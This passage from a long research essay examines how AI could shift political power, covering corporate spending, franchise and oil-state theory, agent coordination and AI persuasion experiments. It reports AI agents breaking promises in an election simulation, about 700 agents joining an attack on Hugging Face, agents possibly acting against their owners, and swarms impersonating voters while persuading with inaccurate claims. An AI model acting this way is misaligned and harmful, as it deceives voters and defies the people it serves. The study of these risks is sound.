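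An agent that manages a company's money could use some of these routes more easily than others. The table describes American law for a company with human owners.

| Route | Where the law requires a person | What the company's money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in Fenwick | An adult citizen casts the ballot | Buy the property that carries the vote |
| Giving to a candidate for Congress | A person must give their own money, up to a limit | Nothing directly |
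| Giving to a super PAC | The super PAC's treasurer must account for the money | Give without limit |
| Buying its own election advertisements | Somebody must certify the spending reports | Spend without limit |
| Lobbying | The law defines a lobbyist as an individual | Hire as many lobbyists as it can afford |
| Choosing where to invest | No specifically political step | Reward one government and avoid another |

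The first two routes depend on a person's legal status, so more money helps only indirectly. Federal law forbids giving money in somebody else's name, so an agent could not legally get around the limit on gifts to candidates by paying 1,000 people to give $3,500 each. The other routes mostly need a person to sign or report something, and that person may have had no part in the decision. A treasurer can truthfully report a $5 million gift without knowing whether a chief executive or a program chose to make it.

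Of the ways to turn property into political influence, investment requires the least paperwork. If an AI agent decides that a state's proposed tax makes a new factory unprofitable and builds it elsewhere, legislators may withdraw the tax to attract the next factory, even if the agent did not intend to influence anyone. A law against political spending by AI, such as the one Salib and Goldstein propose, would not easily cover this, because a court would have to distinguish a political threat from an ordinary business decision.

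A ban on political spending by AI-run companies would do little about owners who wanted influence for themselves. If such a company paid its owner a $10 million dividend, the owner could give it all to a super PAC. The ban would still be useful against an agent that spent money on politics without its owner's approval.

To show that money directed by an AI agent had changed policy, an investigator would first need company records showing that the agent had chosen the recipient and the purpose, and that nobody had told it to pursue that policy. If the owner had told it to "protect our data centres", the influence would be the owner's, even if the agent had worked out every detail. The campaign money of 2026 does not meet this standard, because its donors were openly pursuing their own aims.

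The investigator would then need to show that the money made a difference. Suppose an agent funds 20 legislators and 14 of them vote for a bill, compared with 10 of 20 similar legislators who received nothing. The agent may have chosen people who already agreed with it. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had voted alike on earlier versions of the bill and diverged only after the payments. Internal messages and a close look at other donors who paid the legislators at the same time could help show why they changed their minds. Investigators can do this only if companies keep the agent's records and the law lets outsiders read them.

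## Whether a state that does not need its people's work still serves them

Most people have too little money to buy much influence, but governments have had reason to listen to them because they needed people's taxes, work and willingness to fight. The arguments about the intelligence curse, AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment all depend on the assumption that a government without these needs would serve people less well. No country has yet tested this with AI. The nearest evidence comes from the period when ordinary people first won the vote, and from countries whose governments rely on oil revenue.

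### Why the rich once agreed to share power

In the nineteenth century, most Western countries extended the franchise, the right to vote, to poorer people who were likely to vote for higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that ruling elites agreed because they feared a revolution and could not credibly promise to share their wealth. An elite has a reason to share its wealth while crowds are in the streets, but it can stop once they go home. The vote lets people set taxes themselves in later years, so they no longer have to trust the elite to keep sharing.

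Suppose 90% of people are poor and earn 50 a year, and the other 10% are rich and earn 550, so the average is 100. This example uses illustrative figures and Acemoglu and Robinson's method. Taxes cannot exceed 40%, because above that rate people would move their work and capital out of the taxed economy. A 40% tax that paid for an equal grant to everyone would leave a poor person with 70 a year and a rich person with 370. A revolution would destroy about two fifths of the economy. The poor would divide the rest and have 65 a year each, and the rich would have nothing. The poor get a chance to revolt in one year out of ten on average, and they value receiving 1 a year forever the same as receiving 10 today.

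| What the elite does during unrest | What each poor person expects in total | Does a revolution, worth 650, look better? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | Yes |
| Pays the grant for one year | 520 | Yes |
| Pays the grant in every year of unrest | 538 | Yes |
| Gives people the vote | 700 | No |

Even people who expected to get the vote at the next outbreak would value waiting at only about 615. The elite therefore gives them the vote now, which costs each rich person 180 a year but lets them keep the other 370.

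People who can threaten a revolution more often may be less likely to get the vote. If they could threaten one in three years out of four, the elite would have to pay them so regularly that the payments would be worth 655, and the elite could keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy. A transfer of property can also last longer than a promise of income. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, when its rulers feared communism, and did not become a democracy until much later.

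### What changes when repression gets cheaper

In the model, the elite cannot suppress a revolt. Suppose it could, at a yearly cost to each rich person of 120 for soldiers and police and 80 in output lost to strikes. Giving people the vote would still cost less than the total of 200. Automation could reduce either part of that total.

| What machines replace | Yearly cost of repression | Yearly cost of the vote | Cheaper for the elite |
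|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 + 80 = 200 | 180 | The vote |
| Most soldiers and police | 40 + 80 = 120 | 180 | Repression |
| Workers who strike | 120 + 0 = 120 | 180 | Repression |
| Both | 40 + 0 = 40 | 180 | Repression |

In this example, either change is enough to make the elite choose repression. Wages are constant in the table, but if machines did most of the work, poor people might earn 10 instead of 50. With average income still at 100, a 40% tax would bring their income to 46 a year, less than they could get from a revolution. The vote would prevent a revolution only if the state could tax at more than about 61%. Automation could therefore give people more reason to revolt while making it harder for them to succeed.

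In established democracies, citizens already have the vote, so the question is whether an elite would take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it cannot, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. If it could, a rich person who would keep 370 a year in a democracy could have 510 under the cheapest form of repression. But if the plotters would lose everything in a failed coup, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 73%. When repression costs 120, the chance must be above 86%, and when it costs 200, even a coup that was certain to succeed would leave them worse off. Courts, parties and loyal officers can protect democracy by making a coup less likely to succeed, even after repression has become cheap.

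The model also assumes that the poor act together. In it, anyone who stays home during the revolution gets none of the proceeds, which removes the free-rider problem that keeps citizens passive in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model. Real protesters seldom have such a clear personal reward. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the franchise paper, so anyone using its formal results should read both.

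### How well the theory fits the history

Britain is their most detailed case. Earl Grey, who introduced the reform that became law in 1832, told Parliament he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, a conservative majority in one chamber of parliament blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and accepted it in 1918 after an economic crisis, mass protests and revolutions abroad.

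The reforms seem to have changed what governments did. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. This fits the theory, but industrial growth and competition between states could also have encouraged governments to build schools. Later work by two of the same economists suggests that the vote is a less certain route to equality. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy does not reduce inequality everywhere, and that inequality tends to rise after democratisation in some conditions, such as when land ownership is very unequal.

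### Other reasons for extending the vote

If fear of revolution was the main reason, automation is a serious danger to democracy. Other explanations lead to different predictions.

One explanation for the spread of the vote is that people changed their minds about who deserved it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this explanation for British women, whose campaigns caused disorder but did not threaten a revolution. They doubt that it explains why the poor got the vote, because the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies long after Britain and France. If beliefs matter most, the vote should survive automation as long as citizens, judges and officers think taking it away would be wrong. Such beliefs may be stronger now than in 1867, when Britain extended the vote to many working-class men, since most people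 in rich democracies have grown up with universal suffrage.

Party competition may also have led states to extend the vote. In 1867 the Conservative leader Disraeli passed a wider reform than the Liberal one he had helped defeat a year earlier, perhaps hoping that grateful new voters would support him. But the reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where his party was strongest, and he lost the next election. Even if party competition is a weak explanation of why people got the vote, it can still help them keep it. A party that needs 51% of the vote has to court people whether they work or not, as long as the election decides who governs.

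A third explanation is that a middle class with only a temporary hold on power gave poorer people the vote to gain allies who would keep taxing the rich after it lost office. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign of this in Britain, where many middle-class politicians feared that the poor would tax them too. Automation might make such an alliance more attractive, because accountants and lawyers who expected to lose their salaries would have more in common with poorer voters than with the owners of AI.

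It is harder to judge whether war service led states to extend the vote. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that states which relied on mass armies faced demands for representation from the people who had to fight. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for the Vietnam War. But Sweden extended the vote even though it was neutral in the First World War, and none of Britain's three nineteenth-century voting reforms followed a mass mobilisation. If war service was the main cause, robot soldiers would remove a reason to give new groups the vote. Existing voters would not necessarily lose theirs, since the United States ended the draft in 1973 and left the voting age at 18.

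Pensioners show that elections can protect people whose labour the economy does not use. They seldom work, don't fight and cannot strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But they also have working children, and most younger voters expect to retire, so pensioners are safer than a whole population whose work had lost its value would be.

### What oil does to democracy

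Oil can free a government from depending on its people for revenue, without any new technology. In a rentier state, the money comes from foreign buyers, goes directly to the government and takes few people to produce. Such a government can keep taxes low, spend heavily to win support and pay for a large security force. According to the theory of the rentier state, people who pay little tax may also be less likely to demand a say in government.

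Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil wealth makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD, and the country's previous democracy score. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it would have without oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products, which take far more people to produce, did not.

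The evidence for the tax explanation was weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, but the link faded when Ross measured democracy two or three years later. Adding taxes to the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so the tax explanation seems to account for a small part of that effect. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces, though they did not employ a larger share of workers as soldiers.

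*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a better test of the tax mechanism, a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers in a "taxation" group monitored their officials more closely, while those in a "windfall" group did not. This supports the idea that people watch their own money more carefully, but monitoring a village official is very different from overthrowing a dictator.

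### Whether the link disappears within countries

Comparing countries with each other can mislead. If the Gulf monarchies would have been undemocratic even without oil, comparing them with Denmark would make oil look like the cause of something older. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own pasts, using data from 1800 to 2006. If oil causes autocracy, a country should become less democratic, or miss a chance to become more so, as its oil income grows. They found no such pattern. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his 2001 article, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he made a similar comparison within countries.

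Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s many governments nationalised the industry and began collecting the money themselves. An average over two centuries could therefore hide an effect that existed only in the last few decades. Andersen and Ross found a clear link between oil and autocracy when they let the effect of oil differ after 1980. According to Ross's 2015 review, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely to.

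It is easy to find a pattern by choosing a convenient starting date, but nationalisation is a good independent reason to expect a change around then. Lall also found support for Andersen and Ross after statistically estimating the data missing from Haber and Menaldo's analysis. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) report a change in the opposite direction in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*.

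The two sides also measured somewhat different things. Haber and Menaldo looked at changes in oil income, while Ross's claim is mainly about its level. A dictator with one good year of oil revenue may spend it and face the same opponents a year later, but one with twenty such years can build a loyal party, a security service and a reserve fund. Studies that include both measures mostly find that a high level of oil income helps autocracies last, while a short-term rise makes no consistent difference.

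In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also argue that it may come from survivorship bias, because the states that lasted long enough to enter the data differ from those that did not. When they correct for this, they find no general curse. Indonesia and Mexico both produced a lot of oil and became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner also suggest that oil may have helped new democracies in some regions to last.

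Oil income that goes directly to rulers has probably helped autocracies survive, at least since about 1980, though the size of the effect outside the Gulf is uncertain. Whether oil weakens democracies is much less clear. Some studies in Ross's review find that it stabilizes them, some find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones.

### Norway and Botswana

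In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of its GDP, a larger share than Iran's in the latest year for which Ross had data. His estimates predict that exports on this scale would lower a country's score on the democracy scale by about half a point, but he saw no such effect in Norway. The country had competing parties, independent courts and a professional civil service long before it found oil in the late 1960s. Norwegians also continued to pay high taxes, so their government still had that reason to answer to them.

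Botswana is a more surprising case because it was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth about 35% of GDP in 1995, the highest share in Ross's data, and his estimates would predict a loss of about 1.6 points. It has nevertheless held competitive elections since independence, though one party won all of them until 2024, when it lost and left office. That long run fits the local studies in Ross's review, from countries including Brazil, India and the United States, which found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in power.

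Norway and Botswana show that a government can receive a great deal of money from a resource and remain democratic. But both still depended on their citizens for nearly everything except that money, so they do not show what happens when a government stops needing workers.

### How far AI resembles oil

The evidence from oil suggests that a boom in AI revenue should do little harm to a rich democracy. The clearest harm from oil is in states that were already autocratic, while the countries that lead in AI include the United States and other established democracies. The harm is also smaller in richer countries. In Ross's 2001 estimates, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by about 0.9 points if its average income was $800, but by less than 0.2 if it was $8,000. Smith and Waldner add that oil revenue arguably paid for decades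 of democracy in Venezuela. But Venezuela still needed its people for most other work. Oil is a weak guide to a country where AI did most jobs, because no democracy has ever had an economy that could do without its people's work.

Another difference between oil and AI is who owns them. Andersen and Ross argue that oil became a danger to democracy when rulers nationalised it and began to collect the profits. Private companies own most leading AI systems, so governments can get the money only by taxing them, and a ruler would find it harder to rely on that income without the companies' cooperation. But the companies and their shareholders would gain the bargaining power that taxpayers lost, which would help most citizens only if those owners wanted the same things they did. A government that nationalised its AI companies to share out their profits would be more like an oil state, and would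 need stronger checks on how it spent the money.

Evidence from oil states may understate the danger from AI that could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and oil workers, because oil states still need people for these jobs. In 1978 the Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and a large army. Oil workers then went on strike, exports collapsed, soldiers began to desert, and he fled the country in January 1979. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the streets, the protests against him would have had much less effect.

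Surveillance is the part of this change that has gone furthest. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites an index by the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, in which at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, 64 of them with facial recognition. Facial recognition can identify protesters without thousands of informers. The count doesn't show that these governments became more repressive, since it includes ordinary policing in democracies. The essay argues more broadly that cheaper surveillance, automated work and autonomous weapons would together reduce citizens' leverage. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't model or test it. It also accepts that strong parties, courts and civic groups protect democracy, and asks whether they would remain strong if the people behind them could no longer strike or refuse to fight.

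### What would settle the question

Researchers could begin with places where the source of tax revenue has changed before people's jobs have. Some American counties already collect a large share of their taxes from data centres, which employ few people. Researchers could compare them with counties that narrowly lost the same projects, which would reduce the risk that the two groups already differed. If the rentier theory is right, officials in the counties that won the projects should win re-election more easily and respond less to complaints about schools and roads. If spending still follows what voters want, the theory would look weaker, at least where state and federal law protect local elections.

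A similar comparison could test the role of force. Researchers could record how often governments make concessions after large protests, both in countries that automate much of their policing and in similar countries that don't. If the first group made fewer concessions after protests of the same size, that would support the claim that automated policing makes rulers less responsive. Governments that already plan to ignore protesters may be keener to buy such systems, so the comparison would need to account for how each government behaved before it bought them.

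The order in which groups lose benefits would help show which explanation of the franchise is right. If rulers respond mainly to the threat of disruption, cuts are likely to fall first on groups whose work machines have replaced, even if those groups vote in large numbers. If party competition matters more, governments are likely to protect large groups of swing voters, whatever their jobs. Pensions are a poor test because most working people expect to need one. Support for the long-term unemployed would be a better test, particularly in a democracy where automation had put many of them out of work and they had begun to vote together.

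## Whether AI agents would act together and could sway voters

AI agents could become a political force of their own only if they pushed in the same direction and voters and officeholders responded. Because agents can't vote, a bloc of them would have to exert influence through what they write, buy, recommend and decide for others. There is little evidence on whether agents would form such a bloc, but much better evidence on whether they can change a voter's mind.

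### Three ways agents could end up on the same side

Suppose a ministry asks the public about a new tax on empty homes, and 1,000 agents send in comments against it. The agents may work for 1,000 different people who each asked for a fair view of the tax, and lean the same way because one company trained the model they all run on. A landlords' association may be running all of them and have told them what to write. Or the agents may have exchanged messages and agreed to oppose the tax, although none of their owners wanted that.

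The comments could look the same in all three cases, but the influence would belong to different parties. If shared training is the cause, some of the influence belongs to the company that trained the model, even if the company never intended the lean. If the association is in charge, the influence belongs to the association. The agents would be a political bloc in their own right only if they had reached the agreement themselves.

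### How much models have in common

Even models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models had more similar preferences.

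Similar preferences do not make agents loyal to one side, because an owner's instructions can override those preferences. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots talked to more than 2,300 Americans about the 2024 presidential election and argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump as the researchers instructed. If rival campaigns used agents running on the same model, the agents would mostly argue against each other.

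But across several countries and models, chatbots instructed to support right-leaning candidates made substantially less accurate claims than those instructed to support left-leaning ones. Training can therefore give many agents a shared political effect even when they follow instructions from opposing clients.

### Agents that agree without a leader

Agents can also converge by interacting with each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of one language model in a group and repeatedly paired two of them at random. Each had to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five encounters, but the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

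With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. Nobody had asked for a common letter, and it arose only because each agent tried to match whoever it met.

Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference for them at the start. In one test, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 model chose between Q and M. They picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 56.3% of the time by their third. The bias came from how they reacted to failure. An agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M in 85% of cases, but one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. A developer who tested each agent alone, before it had dealt with any others, would not have found this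 bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

Choosing a letter differs greatly from choosing a government, because every agent gained from agreement whichever letter won, whereas a tax or an election creates losers. The agents also had no owners with opposing interests, and every group ran on a single model. The finding about small minorities may matter more for politics than the agreement itself, because somebody who controls a few agents might be able to steer a large group belonging to other people.

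### Agents that compete for office

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) did give its agents a resource to compete for, which was energy. The study ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days each, with six agents per world running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to keep going and a little more each time it called its model, and dropped out at zero. It could gain more by solving one of three cybersecurity tasks offered each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, lend, give energy away, stand for election and vote, but the researchers gave them no political strategy.

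In six of the worlds, the elected leader decided who got the tasks. In six others, the agents held the same elections, but the system handed out tasks at random, so winning brought no power. Where the leader controlled the tasks, Zhang and Shang counted ten promises of tasks in return for support and three completed exchanges of a vote for a task. They counted none of either in the other six worlds.

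Real power also raised inequality in the worlds by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines inequality in tasks and in energy, partly because leaders gave themselves more work. But tasks went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. The size of these effects is uncertain because the comparison included only twelve worlds.

This bargaining between rivals produced factions at most. One agent promised another a task in return for its vote, won, gave the tasks to three others and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Agents did sometimes help each other. In the same twelve worlds, they made 34 gifts or loans to an agent that could not meet its next daily charge, and 32 of these were large enough to cover it. When Zhang and Shang changed the rules so that running out of energy had no consequences, transfers almost stopped, but agents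 kept competing for office. Promises of tasks then rose sharply among DeepSeek agents but not among GPT agents, so the way agents sought votes also depended on the model.

The groups were not good at looking after their common interests. In the main comparison, the average agent lasted about 11 of 25 days, although the three daily tasks together yielded almost four times what six agents needed for their daily charge. Some of this failure came from the agents' lack of skill at the tasks. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) is a cleaner test, because its agents only had to agree not to overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models may do better, but agents that cannot sustain a shared resource would struggle to hold a political coalition together.

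### What Moltbook and the July incident show

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to show agents organising in public. People were supposed only to watch while agents posted, voted on each other's posts and discussed founding religions or keeping secrets from humans. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found an exposed Moltbook database that listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site also had no way to check that an account belonged to an agent, so a person could pose as one.

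Nobody knows what share of the posts on Moltbook were directed by people. An owner could tell an agent what to write about, or give it a personality that made certain posts likely. An agent left to itself might imitate the many stories about rebellious machines in its training data. A popular post calling for agents to unite is therefore weak evidence that any agent was trying to unite them. Moltbook is better evidence that one person can easily appear to be many participants.

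In a more serious case in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR (August 2026). Because the agents all came from one developer, the case is better evidence on whether agents can act together than on whether agents with rival owners would.

### How to recognise a bloc that no owner directs

The best evidence that AI agents act together would be agents with different owners taking the same political side against their owners' wishes. Suppose 600 firms each have an agent that comments on a proposed tax, and half the firms support the tax. If the agents cannot communicate, about 300 should argue for it. If they can communicate and 450 argue for it, about 150 are going against their firms, and contact between agents is the likely cause.

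Investigators could separate the possible explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If shared training is the cause | If a common owner is the cause | If the agents agreed among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents communicating with each other | They stay alike | They stay alike if the owner can still instruct each one | They drift apart over time |
| Move half of them to a very different model | The two halves differ more | They stay alike | They stay alike if the new half joins the agreement |
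| Tell them to argue the opposite case | Most comply | They comply if the order comes from the real owner | Some refuse, or only pretend to comply |

The investigators would also need the agents' messages to find out who first proposed taking that side. If a lobbyist had planted a few agents that never changed their position, as Ashery and colleagues did with letters, the lobbyist would have caused a movement that looked spontaneous.

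A bloc might be harder to spot in decisions that owners leave to their agents. Agents that buy supplies for different firms could start favouring sellers that also use agents, without disobeying anyone. Each purchase would look reasonable, and only a comparison with similar agents that had never been in contact would reveal the pattern. No published study has yet found a political bloc of agents that passes tests like these.

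### How far a conversation can move people

An agent working for a campaign doesn't need allies if it can persuade voters by itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Averaged across versions of the AI, their ratings moved 9.4 points further than a control group's. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message the same model had written.

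The most effective approach was to supply many facts, or statements that sounded like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

The AI became less accurate as it became more persuasive. When the researchers combined everything that worked, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In this version the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the AI persuaded people. One model that the researchers told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

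Someone who moves nine points on this scale, from 20 to 29, still opposes the policy, so a nine-point shift does not mean that 9% of people change their vote. Opinions of well-known candidates also move less than opinions on policies. In the election experiment that Vargiu and Nai describe, chatbots raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than the average political advertisement achieves. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points.

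### AI against professional persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to change minds, so the practical question is whether agents persuade better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people on ten questions of British policy. The debaters, who included four world champions, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

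| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed explains much of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its advantage disappeared, and it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The result therefore applies to typed conversation with strangers. A councillor at the door, or a friend, might do better against an AI than these debaters.

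People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Voters are therefore unlikely to protect themselves by spotting errors, and accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

The effects faded substantially. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign would therefore want to talk to voters shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

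### Getting supporters to act

Elections also depend on who votes, and persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

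Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause. This suggests that agents could help a party by getting its own supporters to act, even without changing anyone's mind. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition at the end of a paid survey, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

In the comparison with professionals, participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to canvassers about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, when the researchers offered them another £1, neither group gave detectably more.

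### How a swarm could imitate public opinion

A persuader can sway people by convincing them that everyone else has already changed sides, even without winning the argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Such agents could join online communities, learn the local slang and spend months talking about football or schools before mentioning politics.

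People take the opinions of those around them as evidence, and ten opinions carry more weight than one if they seem independent. Suppose 20 residents are discussing a planned data centre on a town forum, and six of them support it. If ten agents posing as residents joined in to back it, a majority of 16 out of 30 would appear to support it. Most people read such forums without posting, so a few accounts can change what thousands of readers believe their neighbours think.

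Older detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike, such as hundreds that post the same sentence at the same minute. Agents can vary their wording and timing, which makes them harder to detect this way. Platforms also have mixed motives for removing fake accounts, because these accounts increase the activity that attracts advertisers. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a human would help, but many people lack identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous.

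Much of this is a projection, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. The cases they document are less advanced:

- In 2016 a Russian organisation used accounts run by people to influence Americans on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.
- Deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.
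- The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its main purpose seems to be to get its stories into the training data of AI models.

None of these cases meets their full definition of a swarm. The Russian operation may show that fake accounts have little effect, or that human staff were too slow and expensive to reach enough people, which agents could change. The operation also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure than votes.

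A swarm normally works for whoever runs it, but Schroeder and colleagues suggest that it might drift from its original rules as the agents develop their own norms. They cite the experiment with letters, which makes such drift conceivable but gives little evidence about whether agents would drop a political goal that their owner keeps repeating.

### Attention, distrust and rival campaigns

Persuasion experiments pay participants for their attention. In the comparison with debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would give to a campaign's text message. Agents could lower the cost of long conversations, but they cannot make voters want to have them. If a campaign got 2% of voters into a long conversation that moved each by 12 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.24 points. An advertisement that moved people by only half a point would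 do slightly better if it reached half of all voters, with an average shift of 0.25 points.

In March 2026, Verasight's *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans whether they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterm elections. Most people in every age group said they would not, from 53% of those aged 30 to 49 to 78% of those 65 and over. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which studied how people in the United States and Britain judge political outreach that uses AI before they experience it, argues that negative views could limit how many people it reaches and damage trust in the campaigns that use it.

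Distrust seems to protect people less once they start talking to an AI. Participants in the American election experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still swayed them. Research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive either. A more specific warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two American studies, with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, in which a short warning before the conversation cut the AI's effect by a little under half.

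The other side can use agents too. If two opposing campaigns reach the same voters with equally good agents, much of the agents' effect should cancel out, as with opposing advertisements. The remaining effect depends on which campaign reaches more people. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest swarms could simply neutralise malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest campaigners will not impersonate voters.

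Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models would have some power, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for and how well. But a campaign that a large company turned away could use another model. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of the possible replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released less than a year earlier.

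## Whether spreading ownership would keep people in control

If influence goes mostly to whoever owns AI agents, an obvious remedy is to make everyone an owner. Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed versions of this, ranging from a yearly cheque to public ownership of half the industry. The proposals differ in how much money people would get, and even more in who would decide what the agents do. For example, a bank that uses AI agents for lending can pay citizens a dividend without giving them any say in who gets a loan.

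### Moravec's pension from birth

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagined people living on taxes from companies run by robots. He expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing first, while people worked to serve and amuse one another. But robots would not buy haircuts or concert tickets, so money would collect in the automated industries, and fewer people could afford their products.

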